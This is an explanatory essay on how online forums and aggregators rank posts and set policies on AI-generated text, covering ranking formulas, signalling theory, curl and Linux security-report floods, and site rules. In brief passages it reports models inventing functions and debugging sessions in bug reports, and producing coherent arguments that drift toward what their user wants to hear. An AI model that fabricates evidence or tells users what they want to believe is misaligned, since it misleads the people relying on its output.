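# AI-generated content in online communities: quality, flagging, labels and topic filters

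## How communities sort posts, and what cheap text changes

An aggregator is a website where members submit links or short texts, and other members' votes decide which submissions most visitors see. Forums work similarly, except that members usually post their own writing. On both kinds of site, readers rather than editors sort the posts. For most of the web's history, readers could just about keep up with new posts, partly because a post took longer to write than to read.

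Language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and its rivals, removed that limit. Communities now disagree about how to handle generated text, meaning text that a language model wrote wholly or mostly. Some people want to judge every post by its quality, regardless of where it came from. Others want to keep generated text out, label it, or give readers filters that hide whole topics.

Six sites come up repeatedly in the argument. Hacker News is a link aggregator owned and funded by the startup investor Y Combinator, where members may submit "anything that good hackers would find interesting". Lobsters is a smaller site about computing. New members need an invitation, and, as a user explained in *Why Lobste.rs Is Better Than Hacker News*, anyone who submits a link must tag it from a fixed list of subjects. Reddit is much larger than both, with about 121 million daily users in 2025 across many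 thousands of boards called subreddits, each with its own topic and rules. Stack Overflow is a question-and-answer site for programmers, where votes move the better answers up the page. LessWrong is a forum for long essays on reasoning and artificial intelligence. The EA Forum is the discussion site of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time.

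### From the new queue to the front page

On an aggregator, a new post starts in the new queue, which lists everything members have posted, newest first. Few readers look there, but if enough of them vote for a post, the site's software moves it into a ranked list. Most visitors read only the first page of that list, called the front page.

The ranking sets votes against age. Shirriff (2013), in *How Hacker News ranking really works*, tracked the top sixty stories on the site for several days and found that they mostly followed a published formula:

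score = (votes − 1)^0.8 ÷ (age in hours + 2)^1.8 × penalties

Age has the larger exponent, so every story eventually sinks. Leaving penalties aside, a ten-hour-old story with 101 votes scores about 0.45, while a one-hour-old story with 11 votes scores about 0.87 and ranks higher. Lobsters gets a similar result with a different formula. Raykar (2026) read the site's open-source code and explains in *How the Lobsters front page works* that votes count logarithmically and age counts linearly, at one unit for every 22 hours. A story therefore needs roughly ten times the points to hold its place against one that arrived 22 hours later.

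Does this machinery find the best posts? Up to a point. Stoddard (2015), in *Popularity and Quality in Social News Aggregators*, recorded votes on Hacker News and Reddit every ten minutes for about two weeks in 2014. He defined a post's quality as the score it would get if every post went before the same number of people, and estimated it by correcting for each post's position on the page. Among posts that received a reasonable amount of attention, the correlation between quality and actual score was 0.80 on Hacker News and between 0.54 and 0.75 in five subreddits. (This is quality as the voters see it, of course. A crowd with poor taste would do just as well on the test.)

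The problem comes earlier in the process, as only 1,500 of the roughly 5,000 stories submitted to Hacker News in those two weeks reached the ranked list. Luck mattered a lot even among those. Stoddard compared stories that entered the list within half an hour of submission with exactly three upvotes, so that they differed mainly in what else was on the list at that moment. Those that landed on the first page, which shows the top thirty, finished with a median of 35 votes, compared with 5 for those that landed on the second page.

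A few early votes can determine how widely a post is seen. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) describes experiments on Reddit in which randomly assigned votes shifted the later scores of posts and comments. It also estimates that only a very small share of daily visitors vote, so Reddit's sorting depends on the few people who read and vote on new posts.

Besides voting, members can flag a post to report that it breaks the rules or does not belong. On Hacker News, flags push a story down the ranking, and a story with enough of them goes "dead", which hides it from everyone who has not chosen to see dead posts. Other members can vouch for a dead post and bring it back. Stories there have no downvote button, so a reader who finds one dull but within the rules can only ignore it or click "hide", which removes it only from that reader's view. On Lobsters, a flag works as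 a downvote.

Moderators can remove posts or override the ranking. Hacker News pays its moderators. On Reddit, unpaid volunteers moderate each subreddit, and employees handle matters that affect the whole site. Moderators can have more influence than outsiders see. In 2013 Shirriff estimated that about 20% of front-page stories on Hacker News, and 38% of those on the second page, carried some penalty, though he could not tell whether flags or administrators were responsible. Either way, votes alone did not determine communities' front pages even before language models arrived.

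### Three complaints

When members of these sites complain about "AI posts", they may mean that a language model wrote the posts, that too many posts are about AI, or that the posts are lazy, a complaint that long predates language models. The popular term "AI slop", meaning generated material that people publish in bulk or with little care, adds to the confusion by mixing origin with effort.

Lobsters has a topic tag for vibe coding, which is making software by prompting a language model with little or no reading of the resulting code. *Proposal* (2026), a member's post there from February 2026, described how others had begun to put this tag on anything made with a model's help, while some flagged the same posts as spam. Neither practice worked well. The tag was meant to gather posts on one subject, and people who followed it for serious discussion of programming with models now got generated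 posts on any subject. The spam flags puzzled members who saw no advertising. A generated essay about databases, if its author tags it correctly, goes under databases, so a reader who hides the vibe coding tag will still see it.

A rule against generated text doesn't help readers who are tired of AI news, because it leaves a careful, hand-written account of the latest model release on the front page. Such a rule can also catch posts it wasn't meant to catch, because people who write about language models need to quote them. In a policy discussion archived in 2025, LessWrong allowed posts to include model output below the site's usual quality standards if the author marked it as a quotation. Conversely, a filter for AI as a topic would miss Raykar's article on ranking, which is not about AI but includes an interactive demonstration that he describes as "mostly vibecoded".

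The third complaint has the longest history. In *Ask HN* (2011), Paul Graham (pg), who founded Hacker News, asked members how to stop the site's decline. He wrote that the problem was mean or dumb comments that still got many upvotes. The site's moderator, dang (2024), described much the same problem as harder than spam. He wrote that members were good at flagging bad actors, but he was troubled by poor comments "by otherwise good users" who did not realise they were doing any harm. Even a perfect ban on generated text would remove none of these comments, and readers tired of AI as a topic would still see good essays about it if the site filtered perfectly for quality.

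The two complaints overlap. In July 2026 the moderators of the EA Forum (2026) reported low-effort generated posts that opened by assuring readers that the author had substantially edited the text. Both complaints apply to such posts, which is probably why people so often treat the two as one.

### What effort used to prove

Stack Overflow's blog post *the value of downvoting or how hacker news gets it wrong* (2009) quoted a user who disliked downvotes on honest answers. The user said that, to the person who wrote the answer, a downvote means "You spent your valuable time, but we don't care." Nobody at the time would have questioned the first half of that, because an answer only appeared on the page if someone had spent time on it.

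Oxide, a computer company, bases its staff guidance on language models on the same assumption. Oxide argues that readers presume the writer has done more intellectual work than they will have to do, and that generated prose breaks this "social contract of sorts". *legibility of effort*, a June 2026 essay on the blog eieio.games, argues that although plenty of writing on the internet was bad, bothering to write it was a fair sign that the writer cared.

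Brooks (2026) gives an example of the reversal. A friend of his who tutors high-school students sent a parent the usual weekly progress update and received a 3,000-word email with section headings and the son's name in bold throughout. At 250 words a minute, the email would take twelve minutes to read, and Brooks guesses that it took seconds to produce.

A post's quality doesn't depend on how long it took to write, but readers have to decide what to read before they can judge quality, so they rely on signs they can see at a glance. Length and polish were weak signs, since a crank can also write at length, but they did take effort. Wojtowicz and DeDeo (2024), in *Undermining Mental Proof*, explain why that effort mattered using signalling theory, the part of economics that studies when an action can be trusted as evidence about the person who takes it. An action separates two kinds of people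 when it is worthwhile for only one of them. Suppose a clear, detailed post takes an expert an hour and takes someone who knows nothing about the subject a week. Only the expert will bother, so the post is evidence of expertise. If a model lets both of them produce it in a minute, the post no longer helps readers tell them apart. If the model only halves the time each of them needs, the expert is still much faster, so the post remains some evidence of expertise.

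So under this theory, a sign of effort loses value only to the extent that the tool helps careless writers more than careful ones. There is reason to expect this for forum posts, since a careful writer who uses a model still has to check its output.

The best measurement of such a loss comes from a job market. Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied more than five million applications on Freelancer.com, a site where people bid for short contracts. In April 2023 the site gave some of its paying members a button that wrote a cover letter to fit the job description. The researchers scored each letter by how closely its keywords matched the job post. The correlation between a closer match and hearing back from the employer fell by 52% after the button was introduced. The workers who had written the least tailored letters gained the most from the tool, as the theory suggests.

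The decline also affected letters written without the button. Employers could not tell which letters were which, so they gave less weight to any well-fitted letter, and people who still wrote their own lost credit for the work. Employers also relied more on workers' reputation scores on the site, which are harder to fake. The correlation between those scores and callbacks rose by 22%, which favours people who are already established. If readers of an aggregator behave the same way, they will rely more on names and websites they know, and a good first post from a stranger will find it harder to get attention.

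That is an inference, though. Employers on Freelancer.com are spending money and can see a ready-made reputation score, unlike someone scrolling through a list of links. GPT-4 also came out a month before the button, so the button may not account for the whole decline.

### The arithmetic of a longer queue

Adding posts can leave readers worse off even when some of the new posts are good. Suppose members submit 100 posts a day and 40 are worth reading. Someone who opens posts at random opens an average of 2.5 (100 ÷ 40) for each good one. If another 100 generated posts arrive each day and 5 of them are good, there are 45 good posts out of 200, and the reader opens about 4.4 (200 ÷ 45) for each good one. The signal-to-noise ratio, the ratio of posts worth reading to the rest, falls from 40:60 to 45:155.

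The site has more good posts than before, but a reader with time to open twenty posts now finds four or five good ones instead of eight. If each bad post takes two minutes to recognise, the time wasted per good post rises from three minutes to about seven. This happens because the new posts are worse than average, whether or not a machine wrote them. If more than 40 of the new hundred had been good, readers would have gained.

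People choose which posts to open by their titles and the sites they link to, and they can close an obviously generated page after a sentence or two. Visitors to the front page are further protected because readers of the new queue have already sorted the posts. That sorting takes those readers nearly as much effort as opening posts at random would.

When posts arrive faster, each one also spends less time on the page. That time equals the number of slots on the page divided by the rate at which new posts arrive. On a page with 30 slots, a post stays for 3 hours if 10 posts arrive an hour, and for 90 minutes if 20 do. In a queue sorted strictly by time, this follows directly, because each post leaves the page once 30 newer ones have arrived. On a ranked page it holds on average, counting only the posts that get onto the page. Stoddard's figure of 5,000 Hacker News submissions in about two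 weeks is about 15 an hour, so a story in 2014 had around two hours on a 30-slot page of new submissions.

If readers cast 1,000 votes a day, doubling the number of posts from 100 to 200 cuts the average from 10 votes per post to 5. Real votes are far from evenly distributed, and good posts would keep theirs if voters could skip every bad post without losing any time. But the good posts would still be in view for half as long, because new posts would replace them twice as fast. Suppose that one in ten people who see a certain good post upvote it, and that it needs three votes to get out of the new queue. If 50 people see it, its chance is about 88%. If only 25 see it because the page turned over twice as fast, its chance drops to about 46%, even though the post and the voters' judgement are the same.

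More voters would fix this, and a site whose readership grows along with its submissions may see no change. Reposting also helps, although each repost adds to the queue. Stoddard cites a 2013 study by Eric Gilbert, which found that over half of the popular images on Reddit had been submitted at least once before they caught on.

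## The case for judging posts by quality, whatever their origin

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of rejecting a claim because of where it came from rather than because of anything wrong with it. People who want sites to judge posts by quality alone often start by pointing to this fallacy. *Opposing the Ban on AI-Generated/Edited Comments on HN*, a comment written against Hacker News's ban, says that dismissing an insightful comment solely because a model helped to write it is an example. It argues that the site really wants to prevent shallow, generic or spammy comments, which the rules already cover.

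An EA Forum member, midtermist12, published an essay written with a model's help, and the most upvoted comments were about its signs of AI. In *midtermist12's quick takes*, the member later accepted that readers may use such signs to decide what to read, but argued that once they have read a post, marking it down for faults they would forgive in a human writer is "essentially pure prejudice".

Another member replied with two comparisons. A reader may expect little of an essay in Comic Sans, a font that unserious people like, but once they have read the essay, the font is no further evidence of whether it is sound: P(sound | text, font) = P(sound | text). But a paper by an academic known for faking data deserves less trust than the same paper by someone else, even after a careful reading, because readers can't tell from the text whether the data are real.

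The right comparison for generated text depends on what readers have to take on trust. They can check a short proof or run a piece of code, and once they have, its origin should stop mattering. But if a post reports how a database held up over six months of use, readers have only the author's word for it, so learning that a model wrote the account is a fair reason for doubt. midtermist12 called these points stronger than any they had heard on the subject, but still thought compelling content deserved similar scrutiny whoever wrote it.

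### Help that nobody objected to

The Hacker News commenter lists spell-checkers, thesauruses and friends who proofread as help that writers already use, and calls it arbitrary to draw the line at AI editing. A commenter on *Editor of Ethics Floats AI-Use Guidelines*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, thought that some uses of models differ from spell-checkers "in degree not kind". Daniel Kodsi, who edits the Philosophers' Magazine, goes further and likens drafting by a model to using a dictionary or conferring with an editor, a defence that *Why Scholars and Students Should Write Their Own Sentences and Paragraphs* quotes in order to dispute. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux and still leads it, wanted the project's documentation to treat AI as "just a tool". He argued on the Linux mailing list that people who send in slop will never label it as such, so rules about origin affect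 only honest contributors (Torvalds, 2026).

The comparison with older tools works well for editing but less well for drafting, where a model, unlike a dictionary, can supply arguments. Stafiniak (2026), one of the view's defenders, describes producing philosophical articles in conversation with the model Claude in *In Defense of Writing With an LLM*. Some of the supporting arguments, examples and citations come from the model, and he keeps them because they are interesting, even where he would not have written them himself.

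Rules based on a post's origin also affect who can post. Many good engineers don't write fluent English, and the Hacker News comment says that a ban on AI editing favours native speakers. midtermist12 also mentions experts who can't structure an argument and parents with only thirty minutes to spare. Stafiniak writes that such people must choose between having AI write up their ideas and leaving them unwritten. His own ideas had sat in notebooks for years because he had a full-time job, but with Claude he was publishing about one article a day.

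Even sites that discourage generated text often accept part of this argument. Daily Nous, in *On the Use of AI in Comments*, asks people not to submit generated comments but says that translation and minor editing may be acceptable if the commenter identifies them. That covers much of what a person writing in a second language needs, but it does little for someone who needs help with drafting because they can't organise their ideas. The argument rests on individual cases, so no one knows how many good posts a site would lose under a ban.

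### Security reports before and after spring 2026

Better evidence comes from open-source software, where anyone can read a program's code and report a flaw in it. A few maintainers must work out which reports deserve attention, as readers of a new queue do with posts. Two projects have described this work in detail: the Linux kernel, which is the core of the operating system, and curl, a data-transfer tool with perhaps thirty billion installations.

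Through 2025 maintainers complained of AI slop in vulnerability reports. In his slides for a talk, *High volume AI vulnerability reports*, Daniel Stenberg (2026), curl's founder and lead developer, showed that one such report blamed a function that did not exist, claimed a crash that did not happen and included a made-up debugging session. On 1 February 2026 curl stopped paying rewards for reports. But Brockmeier (2026), in *Open source security in spite of AI*, reported that Stenberg was also finding that models could catch flaws other tools had missed.

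Then the reports quickly improved. Greg Kroah-Hartman, a senior kernel maintainer, said in spring 2026 that "the world switched" about a month earlier, and that open-source projects were now getting good, real reports made with AI. Willy Tarreau, who works on the kernel's security list, said the list had received 2 to 3 reports a week about two years earlier. Over the following year it received about 10 a week, and he attributed the whole increase to AI slop. From the start of 2026 it received 5 to 10 a day, and most of them were correct.

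By Tarreau's figures, roughly three-quarters of the reports in the middle period were slop, so a maintainer who discarded everything that looked generated would have lost little. By spring 2026, a maintainer who did the same would have discarded many reports of real bugs.

At curl, the share of vulnerability reports that were real returned to 15 or 16%, at or above its level before AI, according to Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026). Better models may not explain all of the recovery, because curl also stopped paying rewards for reports, which presumably put off people who were only after money. But when Stenberg asked, people from more than two dozen other projects said they were seeing the same trend.

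By October, curl had received hundreds of reports within a few months, and all of them involved AI to some extent, so origin was no use for sorting them. When people advised Stenberg to ignore the slop, he answered in *ignore the slop* (Stenberg, 2026) that ignoring real vulnerabilities because AI found them would leave users exposed. He also declined to call the reports slop, since they were typically accurate, "even if much too wordy".

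Accuracy did not save the maintainers any work, though. A good report can take hours or days to assess, and Stenberg notes in his slides that better reports take more time. He also quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of one large program cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Sorting through them at half an hour each took $128,000 worth of engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

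In May 2026 curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. Stenberg, who was already used to 50-hour weeks, wrote in *curl up 2026 summary* (2026) that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time. During one week in October, curl received about ten reports a day, according to Stenberg's newsletter of October 24, 2026. Many reports to the Linux kernel were duplicates, because different people ran the same tools and found the same bugs. According to Slashdot, Torvalds said the flood of reports had made the kernel's security list "almost entirely unmanageable".

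A report can also be correct but of little use. In November a scanning service run by Anthropic, the company behind Claude, sent curl 45 supposed vulnerabilities in one email. Stenberg (2026) reports in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that 41 of them described real problems, but only five were vulnerabilities. The other 36 were ordinary bugs, mostly ones that no user had ever run into. One of the remaining four suggested a fix that would have created the flaw it warned about. The count of five is somewhat lower because the project had recently raised its bar for what counts as a vulnerability. Stenberg said he might reconsider taking part if the findings stayed this trivial.

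Forum posts may not go the same way as security reports, because a security report can come with a reproducer, a piece of code that triggers the bug, which a maintainer can run. Under the Linux kernel's latest guide, people who find bugs with AI should test their reproducers before sending them. If a reproducer doesn't work, the report's validity "should be seriously questioned", according to the guide (quoted in Pogorelec, 2026, *Linux kernel rewrites its security bug reporting rules*).

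Patches, which are proposed changes to the code, are harder to check than bug reports, because a reviewer has to judge whether a change is a good idea as well as whether it runs. Reviewers still complain about AI-generated patches. In November 2026 the kernel developer Lorenzo Stoakes cut back his reviewing, and Tom's Hardware's *Linux kernel reviewer steps down from memory management duties* quotes him as saying that "the amount of time wasted on AI slop is already too much". He said that AI-generated work had grown from something he saw once a week to half of what he saw in review, according to Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds Wonders If Linux's AI-Prompted Patch Flood Has Peaked* (2026). An essay on a forum is also harder to check than a bug report, because there is usually nothing to run.

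### Someone has to read the post first

Votes can reward quality only after somebody has spent time reading. midtermist12 distinguished choosing what to read from grading it, which seems to deal with this problem because it lets readers protect their time. midtermist12 compared this to criminal justice, where police may use statistics to decide whom to investigate but a judge may not lower the standard of proof.

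The two stages are hard to separate on an aggregator, because a post that everyone skips in the new queue ends up in the same place as one that everyone read and disliked. If readers skip whatever looks generated, they have in effect judged it by origin. One member accepted this, replying that courts presume innocence because a wrongful conviction is terrible, while wrongly dismissing a decent post is "really not that bad". That seems right for any single post, but the mistakes would keep affecting the same people, including those who use a model because English is their second language.

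Another answer relies on reputation. In the discussion of the EA Forum's policy, a commenter suggested that people should be free to write however they like and take responsibility for the words they share, and that others will stop listening to them if the result is garbage. This works on a small forum where members know one another's names, but a stranger with a new account has no reputation to lose. midtermist12 eventually conceded part of the objection, writing that the time a human author has to spend is "something of a safeguard" against too much bad content.

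### When fluent text has nothing in it

The moderators of the EA Forum considered leaving everything to votes, which they called laissez-faire, but rejected the idea. They had seen many posts that looked like good posts but, on closer analysis, contained no ideas, or only a couple of bullet points' worth padded with repetition. A participant in the midtermist12 debate pointed out that AI models remove early warnings such as poor spelling without making it much easier to have good ideas. *Why you should almost never use AI to write anything*, a post on the EA Forum, adds that AI writing is wrong in ways that are hard to notice.

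One EA Forum commenter argued that food needs a list of ingredients because nobody can see what is in it, whereas readers can judge a text directly. Stafiniak adds that good prose was never a reliable sign of good thinking, and that academic philosophy is full of elegant writing about muddled ideas. But he also admits that a model can build a coherent case, with citations, that has drifted towards what its user would like to be true. Such a text has plenty of ideas, and even a careful reader would need to know the subject well to see where they went wrong.

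A commenter on JustisMills's *Don't Let LLMs Write For You* suspected confirmation bias, in which readers who expect generated text to be bad notice the bad examples and mistake the good ones for human writing. This is a fair criticism of anyone going by general impressions, but it applies less to the EA Forum's moderators, who had been running a detector on posts and still found fully generated ones "overwhelmingly likely" to be low in quality or off-topic. However, the moderators were describing text written entirely by a model, and the defenders mostly have in mind people who work on a draft for hours.

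### Gwern's standard

The essayist Gwern's *LLM Acceptable-Use Policy*, proposed for LessWrong, falls between judging only the finished text and banning models. It would require a human to improve generated or AI-edited text before posting it. The person posting would have to make sure that the references exist and support the claims, that the text makes sense, and that any edits by the model are improvements. People could post raw output if they presented it as a sample. Moderators would treat any other unimproved output as spam and ban the people who posted it. LessWrong adopted a similar policy in March 2025.

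Gwern's reason is that readers have access to the same models. Anyone who wants Claude's response to a post can paste the post into Claude, so someone who posts the unedited answer only gives others more to read. Under the policy, writing a comment should never take much less effort than reading it. This restores some of the effort that midtermist12 missed, and it still lets people use a model to say something they couldn't have said alone.

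Someone who judges posts only by quality might object that a generated post can be excellent before anyone edits it, and that the rule would make its author change it needlessly. Gwern would probably be satisfied if the author checked the references and left a good draft alone, since he lists fact-checking and curation among the ways a person can add something. The bigger problem is that readers can't tell from the finished text how much checking went into it. Stenberg asks for more visible human involvement in bug reports. He wants a brief opening paragraph in which a human explains the problem, followed by the full report, although a model could write that paragraph too.

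## The case for keeping generated text out

Some arguments for a ban apply even to generated posts that are accurate and well written, because readers may want more from a forum than good text. If generated posts were simply worse than human ones, votes could in principle deal with them, and a site would have little need for a rule about whether a post was generated.

### Someone to talk to

People go to a forum to talk to other people. The Hacker News moderator dang told members in 2023 that the site was for humans to converse and had never allowed bots. In mid-2026 dang called conversation there "a social activity for humans", but added that the moderators rely heavily on language models for other things.

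In *HUMANS.md*, Nedelcu (2026) requires members of his software team to have an AI review their work, but they must themselves write any text meant for colleagues. He thinks it disrespectful to expect colleagues to work through a text when its author couldn't be bothered to write a couple of words.

Readers also lose the chance to ask questions. In a reply to dang in July 2026, a member called grayclhn, who had reviewed hundreds of generated documents at work, wrote that when such a document contains a mistake, the reviewer can't tell whether the author misunderstood the subject or failed to notice the model's error. Another member answered that anyone can paste the document into a model, ask questions about it and get a reply in seconds instead of days. grayclhn replied that a model can almost never explain why the author didn't consider some alternative.

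Later in the same thread, grayclhn wrote someone a long, patient answer, then decided the other person's comment was "clearly" AI-written and regretted the time spent. The other person denied it, but the suspicion was enough to end the conversation.

The moderators of the forum for NixOS, a version of Linux, base their rule on the value of human conversation. In the *Discourse LLM Policy*, they compare the forum with the project's code repository, where contributors may use models more freely if they disclose it. They argue that code is a means to an end, because people write it to get a feature or a fix. They accept that answering a forum question can look similar, since the aim is to solve someone's problem, but they believe people come to the forum partly for help from humans.

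Much of the disagreement with people who would judge posts by quality alone is about whether it matters that a person wrote the post. A curl maintainer wants to know about a real vulnerability whether a person or a model found it. Someone who asks a forum which career to choose may want to hear from a person who has faced the same choice, even if a model's advice would be just as sensible.

### Testimony and vouching

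Forums are full of what philosophers call testimony, claims that people believe because someone told them. Members report that a laptop overheats, that a visa took eleven weeks or that a new library broke their website. A language model has never owned a laptop or applied for a visa. If it writes "mine overheats", that kind of laptop may well overheat, but nobody observed what the post describes, and a reader who counts it as another owner's experience is mistaken.

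Members also risk losing standing when they give bad advice under a familiar name, a risk that a model doesn't face. One participant in the July thread thought this was no obstacle, because the person who posts a text is responsible for its mistakes. That works if the person has checked the claims and has a reputation that others care about, but not if the text describes an experience the person never had. So the testimony argument is strong against generated reports of experience, but weak against text that readers can check for themselves.

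According to a November 2025 copy of Stack Overflow's help page, generated content also may not fairly represent where its knowledge came from, even if the person posting it names the tool as the author. Readers of an honestly labeled answer know that a model wrote it, but they still can't trace it to a manual or to somebody's experience.

Someone who posts a text also implies that they found it worth other people's time. People who type every sentence themselves tend to leave out points they don't care about, but a model will add a fifth caveat without any effort from the poster. Readers who mistakenly assume that somebody chose each sentence then give these additions their attention.

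On an aggregator, however, members constantly vouch for things they didn't write by submitting links. A member who reads a generated article, finds it good and submits it has vouched for it as much as they would for a newspaper story. The need for someone to vouch for a text is therefore a reason to require that a human read and select it, which is close to Gwern's proposal for LessWrong, but not a reason to ban everything a model wrote.

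### "I asked AI, and it said"

Like Gwern, the NixOS moderators point out that readers can ask a chatbot themselves. Human help and attention are harder to get, and the forum is the place to find them. Stack Overflow's help page also notes that AI answers are easy to get elsewhere, according to DevClass' *Stack Exchange dabbles with AI answers*.

In December 2025 a member called embedding-shape asked whether Hacker News should ban replies of the form "I asked Gemini, and Gemini said". Several people compared such replies to searching Google and pasting in the first result. One member defended them, saying that many questions are lazy and that the asker could have had an instant answer from ChatGPT. Another replied that people who ask humans probably don't want a model's answer, just as someone who asks how to make French fries won't be satisfied with a map to the nearest McDonald's.

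This argument assumes that readers could get much the same text by typing their own prompt. They usually could if the text is a pasted reply to a simple question. But a participant in the July 2026 thread argued that once people put their own ideas into a conversation with a model, the result is very different from what the model would have written alone. For example, readers couldn't generate Stafiniak's philosophical articles without his notebooks. A ban on pasted answers is therefore easier to justify than a ban on everything a model drafted.

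### How the rules came about

Stack Overflow's moderators announced a ban on generated text on 5 December 2022, five days after the release of ChatGPT. They did so because, according to Stack Overflow's *Policy* (2026), people were posting thousands of generated answers that took almost no time to make and looked good but were often wrong. Finding the errors often took a close reading by someone who knew the subject, and the volunteers couldn't keep up.

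The moderators called the ban temporary because only those on the site that weekend had agreed to it, and they didn't think they had the right to impose a permanent one. Members then voted heavily in favour of the ban, and it was still in force in July 2026. It covers everything except users' profiles, and it also forbids using a model to reword an answer. Moderators can penalise people for generated posts "even if the posts would otherwise be acceptable".

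The policy still cites its original justification, the low average rate of correct answers from ChatGPT and other models, but this reason has weakened as models have improved, as it did for security reports. The help page's points about sources and human authors don't depend on how often models are wrong.

New questions on Stack Overflow fell from 207,169 in March 2014 to 109,120 in November 2022 and 969 in September 2026, according to *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (Cornelißen, 2026). Nearly half of the fall came before ChatGPT could have had any effect. The later decline fits the moderators' view that people who want a model's answer can get one elsewhere, but it doesn't show whether the ban helped or hurt the site. A Stack Overflow full of generated answers would still have had to compete with the same chatbots. DevClass reports that the company that runs the site has tested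 an assistant that drafts AI answers on other sites in its network.

Hacker News waited longer to write its rule down. In 2025 dang said that generated comments had never been allowed, but that he was reluctant to add this to the official guidelines because the area was fuzzy and changing quickly, and members were handling the problem well. During the December debate, the member tptacek described the site as a common-law system, in which the guidelines resemble a constitution and the moderators' comments set precedents. He argued that people wouldn't read a longer list and would quibble over its wording. embedding-shape answered that newcomers couldn't know about an unwritten rule until they broke it or saw someone else break it.

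In March 2026, Hacker News added the line "Don't post generated comments or AI-edited comments" to its written guidelines, explaining that the site is for conversation between humans. usefulposter's *Don't post generated/AI-edited comments*, a post linking to the new rule, received 4,102 points and 1,582 comments within about a day.

### A rule for papers

SocArXiv, a free server where social scientists post papers before peer review, adopted its rule partly because the volunteers who check submissions were running out of time. The argument from conversation hardly applies there, since people don't go there to chat.

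In November 2025, SocArXiv stopped taking most papers about AI for roughly three months. Its director, Cohen, wrote that the pause was meant to ease pressure on the moderators and give them time to draft a policy. Because the pause applied by topic, it also excluded papers about AI that people had written themselves, although the moderators accepted some empirical research on AI in society.

SocArXiv's *AI Policy*, released in March 2026, bars authors from using generated text verbatim, including whole paragraphs. They may use a model for translation, copy-editing, literature searches and data analysis if they disclose it. The policy also excludes some work regardless of who or what wrote it, such as overviews of earlier research that add nothing new. Its drafters thought models would probably be trained on the rules and might then produce papers that comply with the letter of them.

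engrXiv's *AI Policy* sets out almost the same lists for engineering papers. arXiv, the large server for physics, mathematics and computer science, draws the line elsewhere. TechSpot reports that authors there may generally use models, but that those who submit output without properly checking it face a one-year ban. That is much closer to the vouching argument, because what arXiv punishes is the failure to check.

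### Rules on Reddit

Each subreddit sets its own rules, so Reddit is a good place to see how common bans are. For *AI Rules?*, Lloyd, Gosciak and colleagues (2025) collected the published rules of public subreddits in July 2023 and again in November 2024, when they covered more than 300,000 English-language subreddits. They used a language model to identify the rules about AI, after refining its instructions until its labels closely matched their own.

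Of the 227,737 subreddits that appeared in both rounds, 0.6% had a rule about AI in 2023 and 1.2% had one sixteen months later. Among the largest 1%, the share rose from 8.4% to 17.1%. The overall figures are low partly because most subreddits are small and publish no rules. Among the 99,969 that published rules in 2024, about 4.3% had one about AI.

| What the AI rules contained (November 2024) | Share of 4,458 rules |
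|---|---|
| An outright ban | 55% |
| A ban with exceptions | 24% |
| A requirement to disclose AI use | 18% |
| A mention of images or art | 57% |
| A mention of text | 7% |

(A rule could fall into more than one row.)

Most of these rules were not written with forum posts in mind. Almost a third of the subreddits with AI rules were about art or celebrities, compared with 6% of the subreddits that had only other rules. The rules in celebrity subreddits often concerned doctored photographs. About half of AI rules referred to "content" in general, which would normally include text, but only 7% mentioned text specifically. Yet most of the concerns moderators raised in the same team's earlier interview study were about text.

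The reasons in the rules also differ from the arguments on Hacker News. About 13% cited low quality, 12% inauthenticity and 11% low effort, while fewer than 1% cited the lack of a human author. Many rules gave no reason, so moderators may care about human conversation more than their rules suggest. Lloyd and colleagues also think communities tend to write rules after a dispute. Subreddits for emotional support rarely had AI rules, perhaps because their members already agreed about AI content.

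These counts are now two years old, and subreddits have kept adding rules. Velasco (2026) reported in *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English* that in October 2026 Reddit's open source community barred projects coded with AI.

### Where editing becomes writing

Hardly anyone on these sites defends a bot that posts text no person has read. The difficult cases are posts that people write themselves and then ask a model to improve.

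| Site | A model edits a person's text | A model translates it |
|---|---|---|
| Hacker News comments | Barred | No stated exception |
| Stack Overflow | Barred, including rewording | No stated exception |
| NixOS forum | Not mentioned | Allowed with disclosure, preferably alongside the original |
| SocArXiv | Copy-editing allowed with disclosure | Allowed with disclosure |

MathOverflow, a site for research mathematicians, focuses more on substance. According to its help page, *What is this site’s policy on content generated by generative artificial intelligence tools?*, moderators will probably delete a post if they judge that AI generated its mathematical component. For a mathematician who wants help with English, using AI seems less risky there than on Hacker News.

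The Hacker News ban on AI editing is the strictest of these rules to apply to casual conversation. dang explained in March 2026 that he included editing to protect members who use ChatGPT to fix their grammar. He had seen many of them get flamed for it, and he worried especially about people who were nervous about their English. In July 2025, he had written that the site would be better off with what non-native speakers originally wrote, because members want to hear people "in their own voice".

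This is kindly meant, but the harm it describes comes from other members. A written ban discourages nervous writers from using ChatGPT, but it gives hostile readers a rule to cite against those who didn't see it. dang acknowledged that the rule needs care and said moderators follow the spirit of the guidelines rather than the letter.

One member asked whether getting synonyms from a model counted as editing. Another, BeetleB, pointed out that nobody notices good AI editing, so the bad examples may be a small minority. By mid-2026 dang had found that many members whose posts looked generated had used a grammar checker and didn't think of that as AI editing.

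*Are the LLM-writing rules here fair to non-native speakers?*, a post on LessWrong, objects that the site's rules don't account for the order in which people work. The rules discourage "unedited or lightly-edited" model output, which suggests that the model writes first and the person revises. The post's author, like many non-native speakers, comes up with the ideas and writes a draft, then asks a model to check the grammar and phrasing.

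Most of the reasons for keeping generated text out don't apply to an author who uses a model only for light editing. The ideas came from a person who can answer questions about them, and no reader could get the same post by asking a model. The remaining objections to light editing include the loss of individual voices and the difficulty of telling an edited draft from a generated one. These are real problems, but much smaller than having readers reply to a post with no person behind it.

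### Comments and linked articles

A site can require people to write their own posts and still let them share things that a model made. On the NixOS forum, members may link to a largely generated project if they disclose that in the post, but they must write the announcement themselves. The moderators illustrate the rule with an imaginary program called Boilr. Its announcement can be a few handwritten lines with a note that Claude helped with the project, but it can't be twenty paragraphs of Claude's prose, even inside a quotation box with the same note.

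The arrangement keeps the conversation human and lets members discuss whatever they like, but it hasn't ended the arguments. One member complained that some users search a project's code for signs that a model wrote it and then derail the discussion, even when the author didn't have to disclose anything.

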